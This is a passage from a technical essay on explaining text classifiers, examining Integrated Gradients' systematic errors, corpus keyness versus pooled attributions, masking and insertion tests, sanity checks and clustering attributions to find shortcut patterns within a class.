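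Repo's study extends SACX to another century and to other encoders. It is not an independent replication, because she wrote her dissertation at the University of Turku, where SACX originated, and one of the method's developers supervised it.

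## Is Integrated Gradients a good method to pool?

Filtering and averaging remove accidents: a strange text, an unlucky training run. They do nothing about an attribution method that makes the same mistake in every text. Rönnqvist and colleagues pooled IG scores, so their keyword lists are only as good as IG is on average. A simple error model shows what pooling can and can't repair:

a(w, x) = t(w, x) + b(w) + e(w, x)

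Here a is the attribution of word w in text x, and t is the word's true effect. The systematic error b recurs wherever the word occurs, and the noise e varies around zero from text to text. Averaging over n texts does not change b(w). If the noise is independent across texts and has standard deviation σ, averaging reduces that standard deviation to σ/√n.

Suppose a word has a true effect of 0.10, a systematic error of 0.05 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.50. In a single text, the noise is much larger than both the effect and the error. Averaging over 100 texts reduces the noise to 0.05, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to 0.005. But the systematic error remains, so the pooled score settles at 0.15, and adding texts only makes this wrong value look more certain. Retraining the classifier doesn't help either if the error recurs in every copy. An error of the same size for all words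 would preserve the ranking of averages, but one that differs between words can change it.

The model needs a definition of "true effect", and people can disagree about it. One is the change in output from removing the word. In the small classifier F = 2g − 3gn, removing "good" from "not good" raises the logit from −1 to 0, so by this definition the effect of "good" is −1. IG gives "good" a score of 0.5. The difference of 1.5 is the same in every copy of the text because IG is deterministic. Over the two texts "good" and "not good", the average removal effect is 0.5, while the average IG score is 1.25.

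### The reference input

The choice of reference input is probably the largest source of systematic error in IG on text. Suppose a classifier adds up one number per word, with −2 for "dull", 0 for "the" and 3 for "superb". With a reference of 0, IG returns these numbers. With a reference of −2, the scores become 0, 2 and 5, so "dull" no longer counts against the positive class, and "the" looks like evidence for it in every text of the pool. The ranking of the words stays the same because this classifier is linear and every score shifts by the same amount, but in a neural network the shift can differ from word to word.

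"Dull" scores zero because IG always gives zero to a token that equals the reference, whatever the classifier does with it. This can happen in practice. Bastings and colleagues tested IG on an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, and one of their reference inputs was the token for unknown words. With that reference, every word outside the vocabulary scores zero.

The embeddings of padding and mask tokens can lie close to those of some words, even though these tokens don't normally occur inside a text. Enguehard (2023) argues in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that padding is a poor baseline because training never adjusts its embedding, so it could be very near some words and far from others. The mask token stands in for all kinds of words during training, so its embedding should be about equally close to each of them. In Enguehard's experiments on three encoders, switching the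 baseline from padding to mask greatly improved IG.

### A path through non-words

IG computes gradients along a straight path from the reference input to the text. The points on this path are blends of two embeddings, and most don't correspond to any word. The classifier never saw such inputs in training, so its gradients there may be poor evidence of how it treats language.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to actual words. Starting from the word's embedding, the method picks an anchor from the nearest words in the vocabulary. It adjusts the anchor so that each of its numbers lies between the corresponding numbers for the word and the reference, then repeats the search from the anchor. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment. For BERT on short film reviews, this version reduced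 the average distance between points on the path and the nearest real word from 0.302 to 0.249, so the path still runs mostly between words.

The paper tested Discretized IG on three encoders and three collections of film reviews. One of its measures was comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted probability after removing the 20% of words with the highest scores. On this measure, Discretized IG beat IG and the other gradient-based methods in eight of the nine pairings of encoder and collection, with padding as the reference input.

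Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as the reference, and the result reversed. Plain IG did better than Discretized IG in 26 of 27 comparisons across three encoders, three datasets and three measures. A better reference therefore seems to matter more than a path close to real words. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) have since proposed another curved path in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, which outperformed existing methods on almost all measures in sentiment classification and question answering.

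Enguehard's Sequential IG addresses a different weakness. Plain IG moves all the words of a text toward the reference at once, so halfway along the path every word has been altered. Sequential IG moves one word at a time and leaves the others intact. It did better than plain IG in 23 of the 27 comparisons.

The method has a property that makes this lead less impressive. As Enguehard shows, the scores over one word's embedding add up to:

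Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ(x) = F(x) − F(x with word i masked)

Before normalisation, a word's Sequential IG score is the change in output when the mask token replaces it. The evaluation also hides words and measures the change in output, so it favours the method. The gradients are unnecessary, because running the classifier on the text with the word and then with the mask in its place gives the same number. This matters for pooling because Enguehard needed around five days on one GPU to score 2,000 long reviews with BERT, and a class description may require many times that number of texts.

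Sequential IG also does not satisfy completeness for the text as a whole. For "not good", with absent words set to 0, it assigns −1 to "good" and −3 to "not". These add up to −4, but the output changes by only −1, so pooled scores can be used only to rank words.

### Logit or probability

Whether IG explains the logit or the probability of a class affects which words come out on top. With two classes and a probability p computed from the logit F, the chain rule gives:

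gradient of p = p(1 − p) × gradient of F

At any single point, the factor p(1 − p) is the same for all words, so a method that uses only one gradient ranks the words identically for probabilities and logits. IG adds up gradients from many points, and the factor varies between them, from 0.25 where p is 0.5 to about 0.01 where p is 0.99. IG on probabilities therefore depends mostly on the part of the path where p is near 0.5, which is often where the input is only partway between the baseline and the real text.

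Bastings and colleagues found that, among the gradient-based methods they tested, only IG changed noticeably between logits and probabilities. In one test on toxic comments, IG put the most important token first in 69% of texts when applied to logits and in 27% when applied to probabilities. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, so a rough approximation of the integral was not the cause.

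### Planted shortcuts

Those figures come from a test in which the right answer is known. Bastings and colleagues insert artificial tokens into copies of real texts and let these tokens alone determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- single token: one token signals class 0 and another signals class 1
- token in context: the signal counts only if a further special token is also present
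- ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the class

The altered copies add 20% to the training data. As expected, a classifier trained on the mixture was at least 99.7% accurate on texts with a planted shortcut, while one trained on the original data was at chance (50%). The first classifier must therefore be using the planted tokens, so a faithful attribution method should rank them first. Precision is the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked token for single-token shortcuts, or among the top two for the other shortcuts.

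The test covered short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments. Averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, with IG computed on logits, precision was:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies per text | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| IG, mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) as reference | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| IG, zeros as reference | 0.44 | 0.88 |
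| IG, padding token as reference | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The gradient norm, the crudest method in the table, found nearly every planted token on BERT, but on the LSTM it came last and IG with a zero baseline came first. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. Their advice to prefer the gradient norm is limited to BERT and simple combinations of tokens.

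Small details mattered as much as the choice of method. Taking the mean of the gradient's components instead of its norm lowered precision on BERT from nearly 1 to around 0.4, because positive and negative components cancel. The results come from one training run per classifier. The planted tokens are also new to the vocabulary and perfectly predictive, unlike most words that a classifier relies on.

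A precision of 0.65 on single texts need not be a problem for a class description. If IG ranked the planted token first in 65% of texts and a different random word first in each of the others, the planted token would be far ahead after pooling. But if IG ranked a full stop first in all the others, the full stop would be second on the pooled list. Precision on single texts is 0.65 in both cases, so the methods also have to be compared after pooling.

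### The same comparison after pooling

Ebert and colleagues made such a comparison with BERT. They grouped texts by their highest-scoring words and checked whether the texts that contain a known shortcut ended up in one group. The first test used two-token shortcuts planted in short film reviews. With the gradient norm, one group contained all 227 affected texts and no others. With IG, the best group also contained no unaffected texts, but it included only 85% of the affected ones.

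The second test used a naturally occurring shortcut. Many IMDB reviews state a rating such as "3 out of 10", which reveals the label. Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 reviews that the classifier had predicted to be negative and found a numeric rating in 245 of them.

| Word scores used for grouping | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| IG | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Corpus statistic linking words to the predicted class | 0.12 | 0.19 |

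Precision is the share of reviews in the best group that contain a rating, and recall is the share of all 245 reviews with a rating that are in that group. Picking reviews at random would give a precision of about 0.10, so IG did hardly better than chance. It also did no better than a statistic that uses no attributions.

Pooling over thousands of texts evidently didn't average out IG's errors, which suggests that they are systematic, although there are other possible explanations. Grouping used only the five highest-scoring words of each review, so a digit that regularly came sixth would have had no influence. A pooled average might still have ranked "3" and "10" highly. A different reference input could also have changed the result, given how much it mattered for planted tokens. The result also comes from only one classifier on one dataset. Still, IG missed the numeric ratings here, and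 they are the kind of pattern a developer would hope to find in a class description.

The gradient norm has its own serious drawback. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the class. Its noise also can't cancel in the pool, so it becomes systematic error in the error model. If a word has no effect and its signed scores are normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.50, the average of their absolute values approaches 0.40 instead of zero. The same happens with norms, and words with noisier gradients get higher averages.

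### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A more general objection applies to both IG and SHAP because they satisfy completeness and linearity. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions with these two common properties can be useless for predicting how a model reacts to changes. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

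The theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near a given input, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity the probability of not reporting one that is absent, each for the least favourable model. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both. For any decision rule based only on complete and linear attributions:

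sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

So no such rule is guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof constructs models that have the same attribution but behave differently near the input. With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at F(x) − F(x′). Suppose the input is x = 1 and the baseline is x′ = 0. The function F(x) = x rises from 0 to 1. A second function rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both give the feature an attribution of 1. But if both lines continue past x = 1, increasing x slightly raises the first output and lowers the second. The gradient at x = 1 does differ between them, since it is 1 for the first function and −2 for the second.

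The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary in an interval around the input, and the reference input (or some of the reference data) lies outside the part of that interval under study. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that bend between that part and the reference, as the class of neural networks generally does. These assumptions don't determine how often trained networks behave like the second function. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tables of data and three image collections, but not on text. SHAP and IG were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was near chance on images.

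The theorem matters less for class descriptions because someone who reads "superb" on a word list usually wants to know what would happen without the word, rather than what a tiny shift in its embedding would do. If "without" means replacing the word's embedding with the reference embedding, the reference lies inside the range of changes under study, and the theorem as stated does not apply. IG can still give the wrong answer, as its positive score for "good" in "not good" shows.

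*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate impossibility result that needs only one group of correlated features and very simple functions. Words in a text are often correlated, so this result may be the more relevant warning. To avoid the problem, the paper scores groups of features instead of single ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest asking a specific question and querying the model directly. They prove that enough queries can detect whether a model reacts to a feature, provided the model's output cannot change arbitrarily fast. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 queries give a sensitivity above 90% with no false alarms. Claims about words often take fewer queries to check. Masking "superb" in 1,000 reviews and comparing the outputs takes 2,000 runs of the classifier, and the result doesn't depend on any attribution method.

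### How IG ranks in newer comparisons

Recent work rarely ranks IG first. *DeepFaith* (2025) introduces an explanation method that outperformed every method it was compared with, including IG, on two IMDB classifiers and matched the best of them on news topics. *Learning to Explain* compared thirteen existing methods on BERT classifiers for hate speech, sentiment and grammaticality, and IG was not the best on any of the three tasks. However, that study measured agreement with words that people had marked as important rather than faithfulness.

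*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) compares its method with eleven others on transformer classifiers, but not with IG. The method scored 1.3 times as high as the strongest rival on a test that removes words and measures the fall in probability. However, it also uses a removal test to discard its weaker explanations before averaging the rest, so its explanations had already been selected for doing well on this kind of test.

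For large decoder models, the most useful comparison is *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026). Huang and Chan first show that a popular test is unfair because it keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so methods with generally high scores keep more of the text. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and beat IG, which kept 18. This weakens the evidence against IG in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), where IG often got low or even negative values on a test of this type.

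In Huang and Chan's corrected test, every method keeps the same expected number of words. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five tasks, including two sentiment datasets. On both sentiment datasets, IG beat random scores with both models when the test kept the highest-scoring words, but it did worse than random in three of those four cases when the test removed them. The plain gradient did too, so the gradient norm's success on BERT may not carry over to these models. No method did best on both kinds of test. IG ran with only 16 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so it might do somewhat better with more.

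Other comparisons on large models also show mixed results for gradients. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 failures of language models on realistic benchmarks. Two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) identified tokens that fixed every failure when altered, usually one or two tokens per failure, while the plain gradient missed some failures. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient norms but applies them to the whole distribution of predicted words or to the model's confidence. These two variants significantly outperformed established gradient-based methods in 10 of 12 settings. The tasks were word prediction and translation, so the result may not hold for classification.

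IG's remaining advantage for class descriptions is that its scores have a sign, but a recent result suggests the signs may be unreliable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions for 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into separate patterns. It compared the attributions with the effects of strengthening or weakening each feature. The size of the IG scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network), but their signs did not correlate significantly with the direction of the effects for either classifier. These features are not words, so the finding may not apply to word lists.

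IG is still widely available, including as one of ten attribution methods in the library by Poché and colleagues, and it is fast enough for large pools. Developers who use it on an encoder should compute it on logits with the mask token as the reference. They can then repeat the pooling with a second reference input and distrust any word whose score changes sign or whose rank changes a lot. For BERT, it may be safer to find candidate words with the gradient norm and then mask each one in a sample of texts to see whether the output rises or falls. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on pooled word lists.

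## Does a class description show what the classifier uses or only what the texts contain?

A word list can look convincing even if it was made without a classifier. Linguists have made such lists for decades by counting words, and in the SACX study a list based on TF-IDF fit the texts about as well as the one based on attributions. Training a classifier and attributing its predictions is only worth the effort if the resulting list shows something about the classifier that word counts don't.

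### Word lists made by counting

Corpus linguists call a word key if it is unusually frequent in one collection of texts, the target corpus, compared with another, the reference corpus. The most common measure of keyness is log-likelihood. Gries (2021), in *A new approach to (key) keywords analysis*, calculates it from four counts: the occurrences of the word in each corpus, and the number of other words in each corpus. If O is an actual count and E is the count to expect if the word were equally common in both corpora, then:

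LL = 2 × Σ O × ln(O / E), summed over the four counts

E = row total × column total / grand total

The score is zero if the word is equally common in both corpora. It grows with the gap between actual and expected counts and with the amount of text. Words that are unusually rare in the target corpus also score high, so analysts can give their scores a minus sign.

Counting a word over a whole corpus doesn't show how it is spread over the texts. In the Brown corpus of American English, for example, "staining" is among the top 50 log-likelihood keywords for learned prose, although all 37 of its occurrences are in a single file (Gries, 2025, *Not just frequency*).

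In *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses*, Egbert and Biber (2018) propose text-dispersion keyness, which keeps the keyness formula but counts texts instead of words. A text therefore counts once, however often it repeats a word. In their tests on online travel blogs, this gave better keywords than four other methods. Gries welcomes the idea but thinks it discards too much, because it ignores how long each text is and how often the word occurs in it.

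Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a class occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(w; c) = log₂ [p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c))]

p(w, c) is the share of all texts that belong to class c and contain the word w. Suppose a company has 1,000 emails, 100 of them complaints. "Refund" occurs in 20 complaints and 10 other emails, so its PMI with the complaints class is log₂ [0.02 / (0.03 × 0.1)] ≈ 2.74. For text-dispersion keyness, the expected number of complaints with "refund" is 30 × 100 / 1,000 = 3, far below the actual 20.

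| Word | Complaints with the word | Other emails with the word | Text-dispersion keyness | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 20 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 59.5 | 2.74 |
| kumquat | 1 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 4.6 | 3.32 |
| the | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 0 | 0 |

PMI has the same weakness as a plain average of attributions, because a single email is enough to put "kumquat" first. This also happens with real data such as SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs in SNLI's training set. If the three classes are equally common, its PMI with "contradiction" is 1.577. A word that occurs in one contradiction and nowhere else gets 1.585, so it ranks above "nobody".

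### Correlations that a classifier may ignore

Ebert and colleagues prefer attributions to corpus statistics because a classifier doesn't learn every correlation in its training data. Suppose "popcorn" occurs in 40 film reviews, all of them positive. Its PMI with the positive class is then the maximum possible. But the output of the small classifier F = 2g − 3gn depends only on "good" and "not", so IG gives "popcorn" a score of zero in every review.

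Serrano and colleagues tested how much trained classifiers rely on such correlations. They trained three copies of RoBERTa on each of three datasets: SNLI, the question pairs of QQP, and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. For each label, they took the 50 words most strongly associated with it, excluding very common ones. They then split the test texts containing each word into those that had the label associated with the word and those that had another label. A classifier that relies on these words should be more accurate on the first group.

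On SNLI and QQP, the difference was very unlikely to be chance (p-values of at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷). On QNLI, where the correlations are weakest, the p-values for the three copies were 0.0057, 0.024 and 0.053. So word counts are a decent guide to what a classifier has learned when the correlations are strong, but an uncertain one when they are weak. The test has the advantage of using only natural texts, but it assesses all the words together, so it can't identify which ones a classifier relies on. Texts with the usual label could also be easier to classify for other reasons.

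The next experiment is a better argument for examining the classifier. Serrano and colleagues reweighted the training texts so that thousands of words became less associated with any one label. The retrained classifiers were somewhat less biased but still showed strong evidence of the old bias. The new weights had strengthened the associations between labels and pairs of neighbouring words, and the classifiers may have learned the old patterns from those pairs. A developer who counted only single words in the reweighted data would have thought the problem was mostly gone.

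Counting can still be useful before anyone has trained a classifier. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) examines a collection of subjective and objective sentences using only statistics of the data. The subjective sentences came from film reviews and the objective ones from film summaries, and the most informative features reflected this difference. A developer who had seen these results would know to check whether a classifier trained on the sentences had learned to recognise summaries.

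### How the choice of texts changes the list

A keyness list depends on the reference corpus as well as on the texts it describes. *The Influence of the Benchmark Corpus on Keyword Analysis* (Pojanapunya and Watson Todd, 2021) compared 400 research articles in applied linguistics with five reference corpora: other articles from the same field, articles from related fields, science articles, transcripts of academic speech and the British National Corpus. Only 3 words were in the top 100 of all five lists, and on average two lists shared fewer than half of their words.

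Some of this disagreement is inevitable. The comparison with articles from the same field was a control, and because two samples of the same kind of text hardly differ, its top 100 words include many with low scores. The other differences depend more on which features distinguish the texts from each reference corpus. Prepositions made up 13% of the keywords when the reference corpus was speech, but only 0 to 2.5% for the other three.

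Pooled attributions need no reference corpus, but their scores also depend on the mix of texts. As with "good" and "not good", a different mix changes the scores even if the classifier stays the same.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) use this dependence as a control in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*. They apply one classifier to two datasets, rank the words in each, and look for words that rank high in only one. They expect "great" to matter in any kind of review, whereas "Spielberg" might matter only in film reviews. They score words by attention, the weights BERT uses to combine tokens into its summary of a text, rather than by IG.

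The top words for film reviews included "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating". For reviews of kitchen products, they included "utensils", "thermometer", "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". But a large difference between rankings doesn't make a word a shortcut. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "delicious", for example, is good evidence about a restaurant but rarely comes up in film reviews.

They therefore add a second check, in which they replace each suspicious word with synonyms and measure how much the accuracy changes. In one product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive. Since the two words mean nearly the same thing in that review, the classifier had evidently learned something about "bread" that has little to do with sentiment. The check can miss a shortcut if the classifier has also learned it for the synonyms, and a prediction may change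 only because the synonym doesn't fit the sentence.

### Inserting and masking words

Ebert and colleagues checked their list directly on a BERT classifier for toxic Wikipedia comments. They scored words by gradient norm, kept the five highest-scoring tokens of each toxic training comment and averaged each word's scores over all toxic comments. A word scored zero in any comment where it was missing or outside the top five, so frequent words had an advantage. The ten words with the highest averages formed the list.

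They compared this list with the ten words that had the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the toxic class, and with an existing list of 13 identity terms, such as "muslim" and "bisexual". Researchers use such terms to check whether a classifier treats the mere mention of a minority as toxic. The first two lists excluded words that occurred fewer than 20 times in the training data.

In the insertion test, they added each word at a random position to 10,000 non-toxic comments and measured the average rise in the predicted probability of "toxic". In the masking test, they went through 8,858 toxic comments, replaced every occurrence of a word with the mask token and measured the fall. The standard deviations in brackets show how much the words on a list differ from each other:

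| Word list | Rise after inserting | Fall after masking | Occurrences in the toxic test comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled attributions | 0.41 (0.08) | 0.34 (0.08) | 475 |
| PMI | 0.31 (0.19) | 0.22 (0.10) | 279 |
| Identity terms | 0.06 (0.08) | 0.12 (0.15) | 55 |

The attribution list did best on both tests, and its words were more consistent than those on the PMI list. The two lists share five of their ten words. These five contribute about equally to both averages, so the gap of 0.10 in the insertion test must come from the other five on each list, whose averages differ by about 0.20. Only the PMI list includes "lick", which has many harmless uses, and only the attribution list includes "stupid".

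This is good evidence that the classifier is sensitive to the words on the attribution list, but weaker evidence that attributions were needed to find them. "Stupid" may be missing from the PMI list because PMI does not favor frequent words. Text-dispersion keyness does, so it might have found the word by counting. Ebert and colleagues did not compare against a method of that kind.

If the counts in the last column are complete, at most about one in twenty of the toxic comments contained any of the ten words on the attribution list, and the average fall of 0.34 can only refer to comments that contained the word.

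An average over random insertions can be small even if a word does harm in particular contexts, so the low figures for identity terms do not prove that the classifier handles them well. The classifier gave a toxicity probability of 0.85 to a comment that called something "disrespectful to gay and all other people".

The removal tests by Mor and colleagues included a related comparison between their own formula and a method that skips Anchor. This method scores a word by the share of the texts containing it that the classifier assigns to the class. For any one class, it ranks words in the same order as PMI with predictions in place of labels, because PMI divides that share by a constant and takes the logarithm. Their own formula did better. But a word that occurs in only one text gets the highest possible share if the classifier assigns that text to the class, so rare words probably explain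 part of the difference here as well.

### Appending a sentence

Mor and colleagues also tested words from their lists in whole sentences. They wrote eight short sentences, each built around a top-ten word for some class, and appended each sentence to all the texts with the opposite label. They then repeated the test after replacing the listed word with a similar one or leaving it out.

The paper gives two numbers for each sentence but describes them in two ways. The column heading calls them drops, while the caption says that they are the accuracy before and after the change. The caption can't mean the accuracy before and after adding the sentence. Two of the sentences belong to the same class of the toy reviews, so Mor and colleagues appended them to the same texts, yet the first numbers are 32 and 60. The accuracy on the original texts could not depend on which sentence came later. The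 sensible reading, which also fits the description of the procedure, is that the first number is the drop in accuracy with the listed word and the second is the drop with the substitute:

| Listed word | Substitute | Drop with listed word (%) | Drop with substitute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| disappointed | unsatisfied | 32 | 2 |
| small | usual | 60 | 8 |
| classic | board | 52 | 0 |
| love | animals | 44 | 6 |
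| hand | none | 44 | 2 |
| support | back | 62 | 1 |
| crisis | situation | 62 | 2 |
| crude | none | 57 | 7 |

On average, the drop was about 52 with the listed word and 3.5 with the substitute. The substitutes are the best part of the design because they control for the slight oddness that any appended sentence adds to a text. For example, "People should support others more" is no odder than the same sentence with "back" in place of "support". The pair "disappointed" and "unsatisfied" is especially informative because it suggests that the classifier depends more on the particular word than on its meaning. Other pairs are less closely matched, such as "love" and "animals", which a classifier of reviews should treat differently.

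Mor and colleagues used only eight handwritten sentences and don't report whether others failed. The original texts had at most 200 characters, so one extra sentence made up a large part of the input. They did not try words from a PMI or keyness list either. "Disappointed" and "love" would probably be on those lists, so this test, like Ebert's, confirms that the words matter to the classifier but doesn't show that attributions were the only way to find them.

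### What changing one word can miss

Putting a word in a random position usually makes a sentence ungrammatical. Ebert and colleagues consider this harmless for Wikipedia comments, since many are already ungrammatical, but that would be harder to defend for news articles. Removing words has a similar effect, so the same objection applies to the AOPC tests. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) describes a second classifier trained to tell altered texts from unaltered ones by their embeddings. Its accuracy was close to chance when a whole sentence had been removed, but much higher when words had been removed.

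Both tests also change one word at a time, so the result depends on the rest of the text. In the classifier F = 2g − 3gn, "not" has no effect without "good", so a tester who inserted "not" only into texts without "good" would wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use "not".

Masking words one at a time understates their importance when a text contains more evidence than the classifier needs. If a comment has two insults and either would be enough for a toxicity probability near 1, masking one of them changes almost nothing. Both insults then look unimportant, although the classifier relies on them. Masking all the listed words together would reveal this reliance, but not how much each word contributes.

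Even so, these tests have an advantage over every attribution method. They query the classifier directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend because of their impossibility theorem, so the results show how it behaves on the altered texts.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Another way to separate the classifier from the texts is to keep the texts and change the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) did this for explanations of single images. One check replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, and the other trains a new network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. If an explanation looks the same after such a change, it can't reflect what the original network learned. An analyst relying on visual inspection alone could have mistaken IG's explanations of a network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate ones.

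IG did better on text than on images. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, randomised the weights of a BERT sentiment classifier layer by layer, starting from the output. The median similarity between the old and new word scores was close to zero. Shuffling the labels also visibly changed the explanations. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference between images and text to the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the IG formula, which carries the outlines of an image into its explanation whatever the network does. In text, this factor carries no such outlines, and its effects largely cancel when the scores are summed over the dimensions of an embedding.

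*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be of no use for a practical task. Failing them doesn't prove that a method ignores the network. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), methods can fail for other reasons, and the choice of task has affected earlier results.

There seem to be no published results of either check for pooled word lists, and a method that passes on single texts won't necessarily pass on pooled lists. Suppose two networks with different random weights each give every word meaningless scores with an average size of 0.02. The signs and sizes of the scores in any one text will differ between the networks, so the method passes. But if a developer pools the scores by summing their absolute values, a word with 1,000 occurrences gets about 20 and a word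 with 100 gets about 2 in both networks. The two lists would be nearly identical rankings by frequency.

The check would be easy to add and would take no extra training. A developer can keep the same pool of texts, recompute the attributions with random weights, and count how many of the top 20 words are still on the list. The developer should not reselect the texts using the random network's predictions, because then the pool would change along with the classifier.

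A test with shuffled labels requires training the classifier once more, and the texts should again come from the original pool. SACX's repeated retraining can't replace this test because all 100 of its classifiers learn from the correct labels. If "lyricsmode" stayed on the list for lyrical texts after shuffling, its place there would have to come from the texts or the pooling formula. Its disappearance would support the view that the classifier had learned to use it.

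## How are several patterns or shortcuts within one class found?

A word list can pass every insertion and masking test and still miss a pattern that determines the label of only a few texts. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 film reviews as negative. "Bad" occurs in 300 of them with an attribution of 0.4, and "3" occurs in 20 of them, in ratings such as "3/10", with an attribution of 0.9. Averaging over all 1,000 reviews gives "bad" a score of 0.12 and "3" a score of 0.018, so dozens of ordinary negative words will probably outrank "3". Averaging only over the reviews that contain each word would raise "3" to 0.9, but it would also raise rare words that happen to have high attributions in one or two reviews. The rating pattern is also spread over "1", "2", "4", "/" and "10", so no single token's score reflects the pattern's total attribution.

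A list also scores words separately when the classifier uses them together. In the classifier F = 2g − 3gn, where g and n indicate whether "good" and "not" are present, the pooled score of "good" matches neither its score in the text "good" nor its score in "not good". A developer who first grouped the texts by their attributions would get two groups, each with an accurate description.

### Clustering heat maps of images

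Researchers first tried this sorting on images, where averaging is even less informative. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, point out that a classifier may recognise one ship by its sails and another by its bow or wheelhouse. The average heat map (a picture of the attributions) for ships just highlights the centre of the image.

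Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) computes a heat map for every image of a class with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and then clusters the maps. Spectral clustering links each map to similar ones in a network and calculates the network's eigenvalues, which reflect how well it splits into separate parts. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests distinct groups. The analyst then looks at typical maps from each group.

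SpRAy found four ways that an older type of classifier, trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, recognised horses. One group of heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two highlighted a source tag in the corner, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

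The second discovery is better evidence for clustering, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed it when they inspected heat maps for all twenty classes. A neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make images square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The clusters for "aeroplane" were unusually distinct, which led the researchers to the padding. Changing how they padded the images strongly affected the network's output.

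SpRAy is still used for images. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies it to brain scans after lowering the resolution of the scans and heat maps. The analyst still has to choose the number of clusters. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy to larger collections, calls this decision critical.

### From a text to a vector

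Two heat maps of the same size can be compared pixel by pixel, but the fifth word of one review has nothing to do with the fifth word of another. Ebert and colleagues therefore give each text a vector with one entry for every token in the classifier's vocabulary:

1. Score each token of the text. They mainly use the gradient norm, which found these patterns far better than IG.
2. If a token occurs several times, keep the score with the largest absolute value. Tokens that don't occur get zero.
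3. Keep the five highest scores and set all the others to zero.
4. Divide the vector by its length, so that texts with large scores don't dominate.
5. Cluster the vectors with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres and alternates between assigning each text to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its texts.
6. Describe each cluster by the tokens with the highest average scores in it.

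Suppose the highest scores in one review are 2 for "4", 1 for "/" and 2 for "10". Dividing this vector by its length, 3, gives 0.67, 0.33 and 0.67. A second review has the same scores but with "3" in place of "4". The distance between the two normalized vectors is 0.94. If the scores are positive, two reviews with no high-scoring token in common are 1.41 apart. The two reviews with ratings are therefore likely to be in the same cluster, although the digits differ.

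But a review that depends on "boring" is also 1.41 away from one that depends on "dull". To bring related words closer together, Ebert and colleagues tested a second version that multiplies each vector by the classifier's embedding matrix, which replaces the word scores with a weighted sum of the words' embeddings. This version did slightly worse in most of their clustering tests, perhaps because the shortcuts they were looking for consisted of specific tokens.

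### A planted rule and a real one

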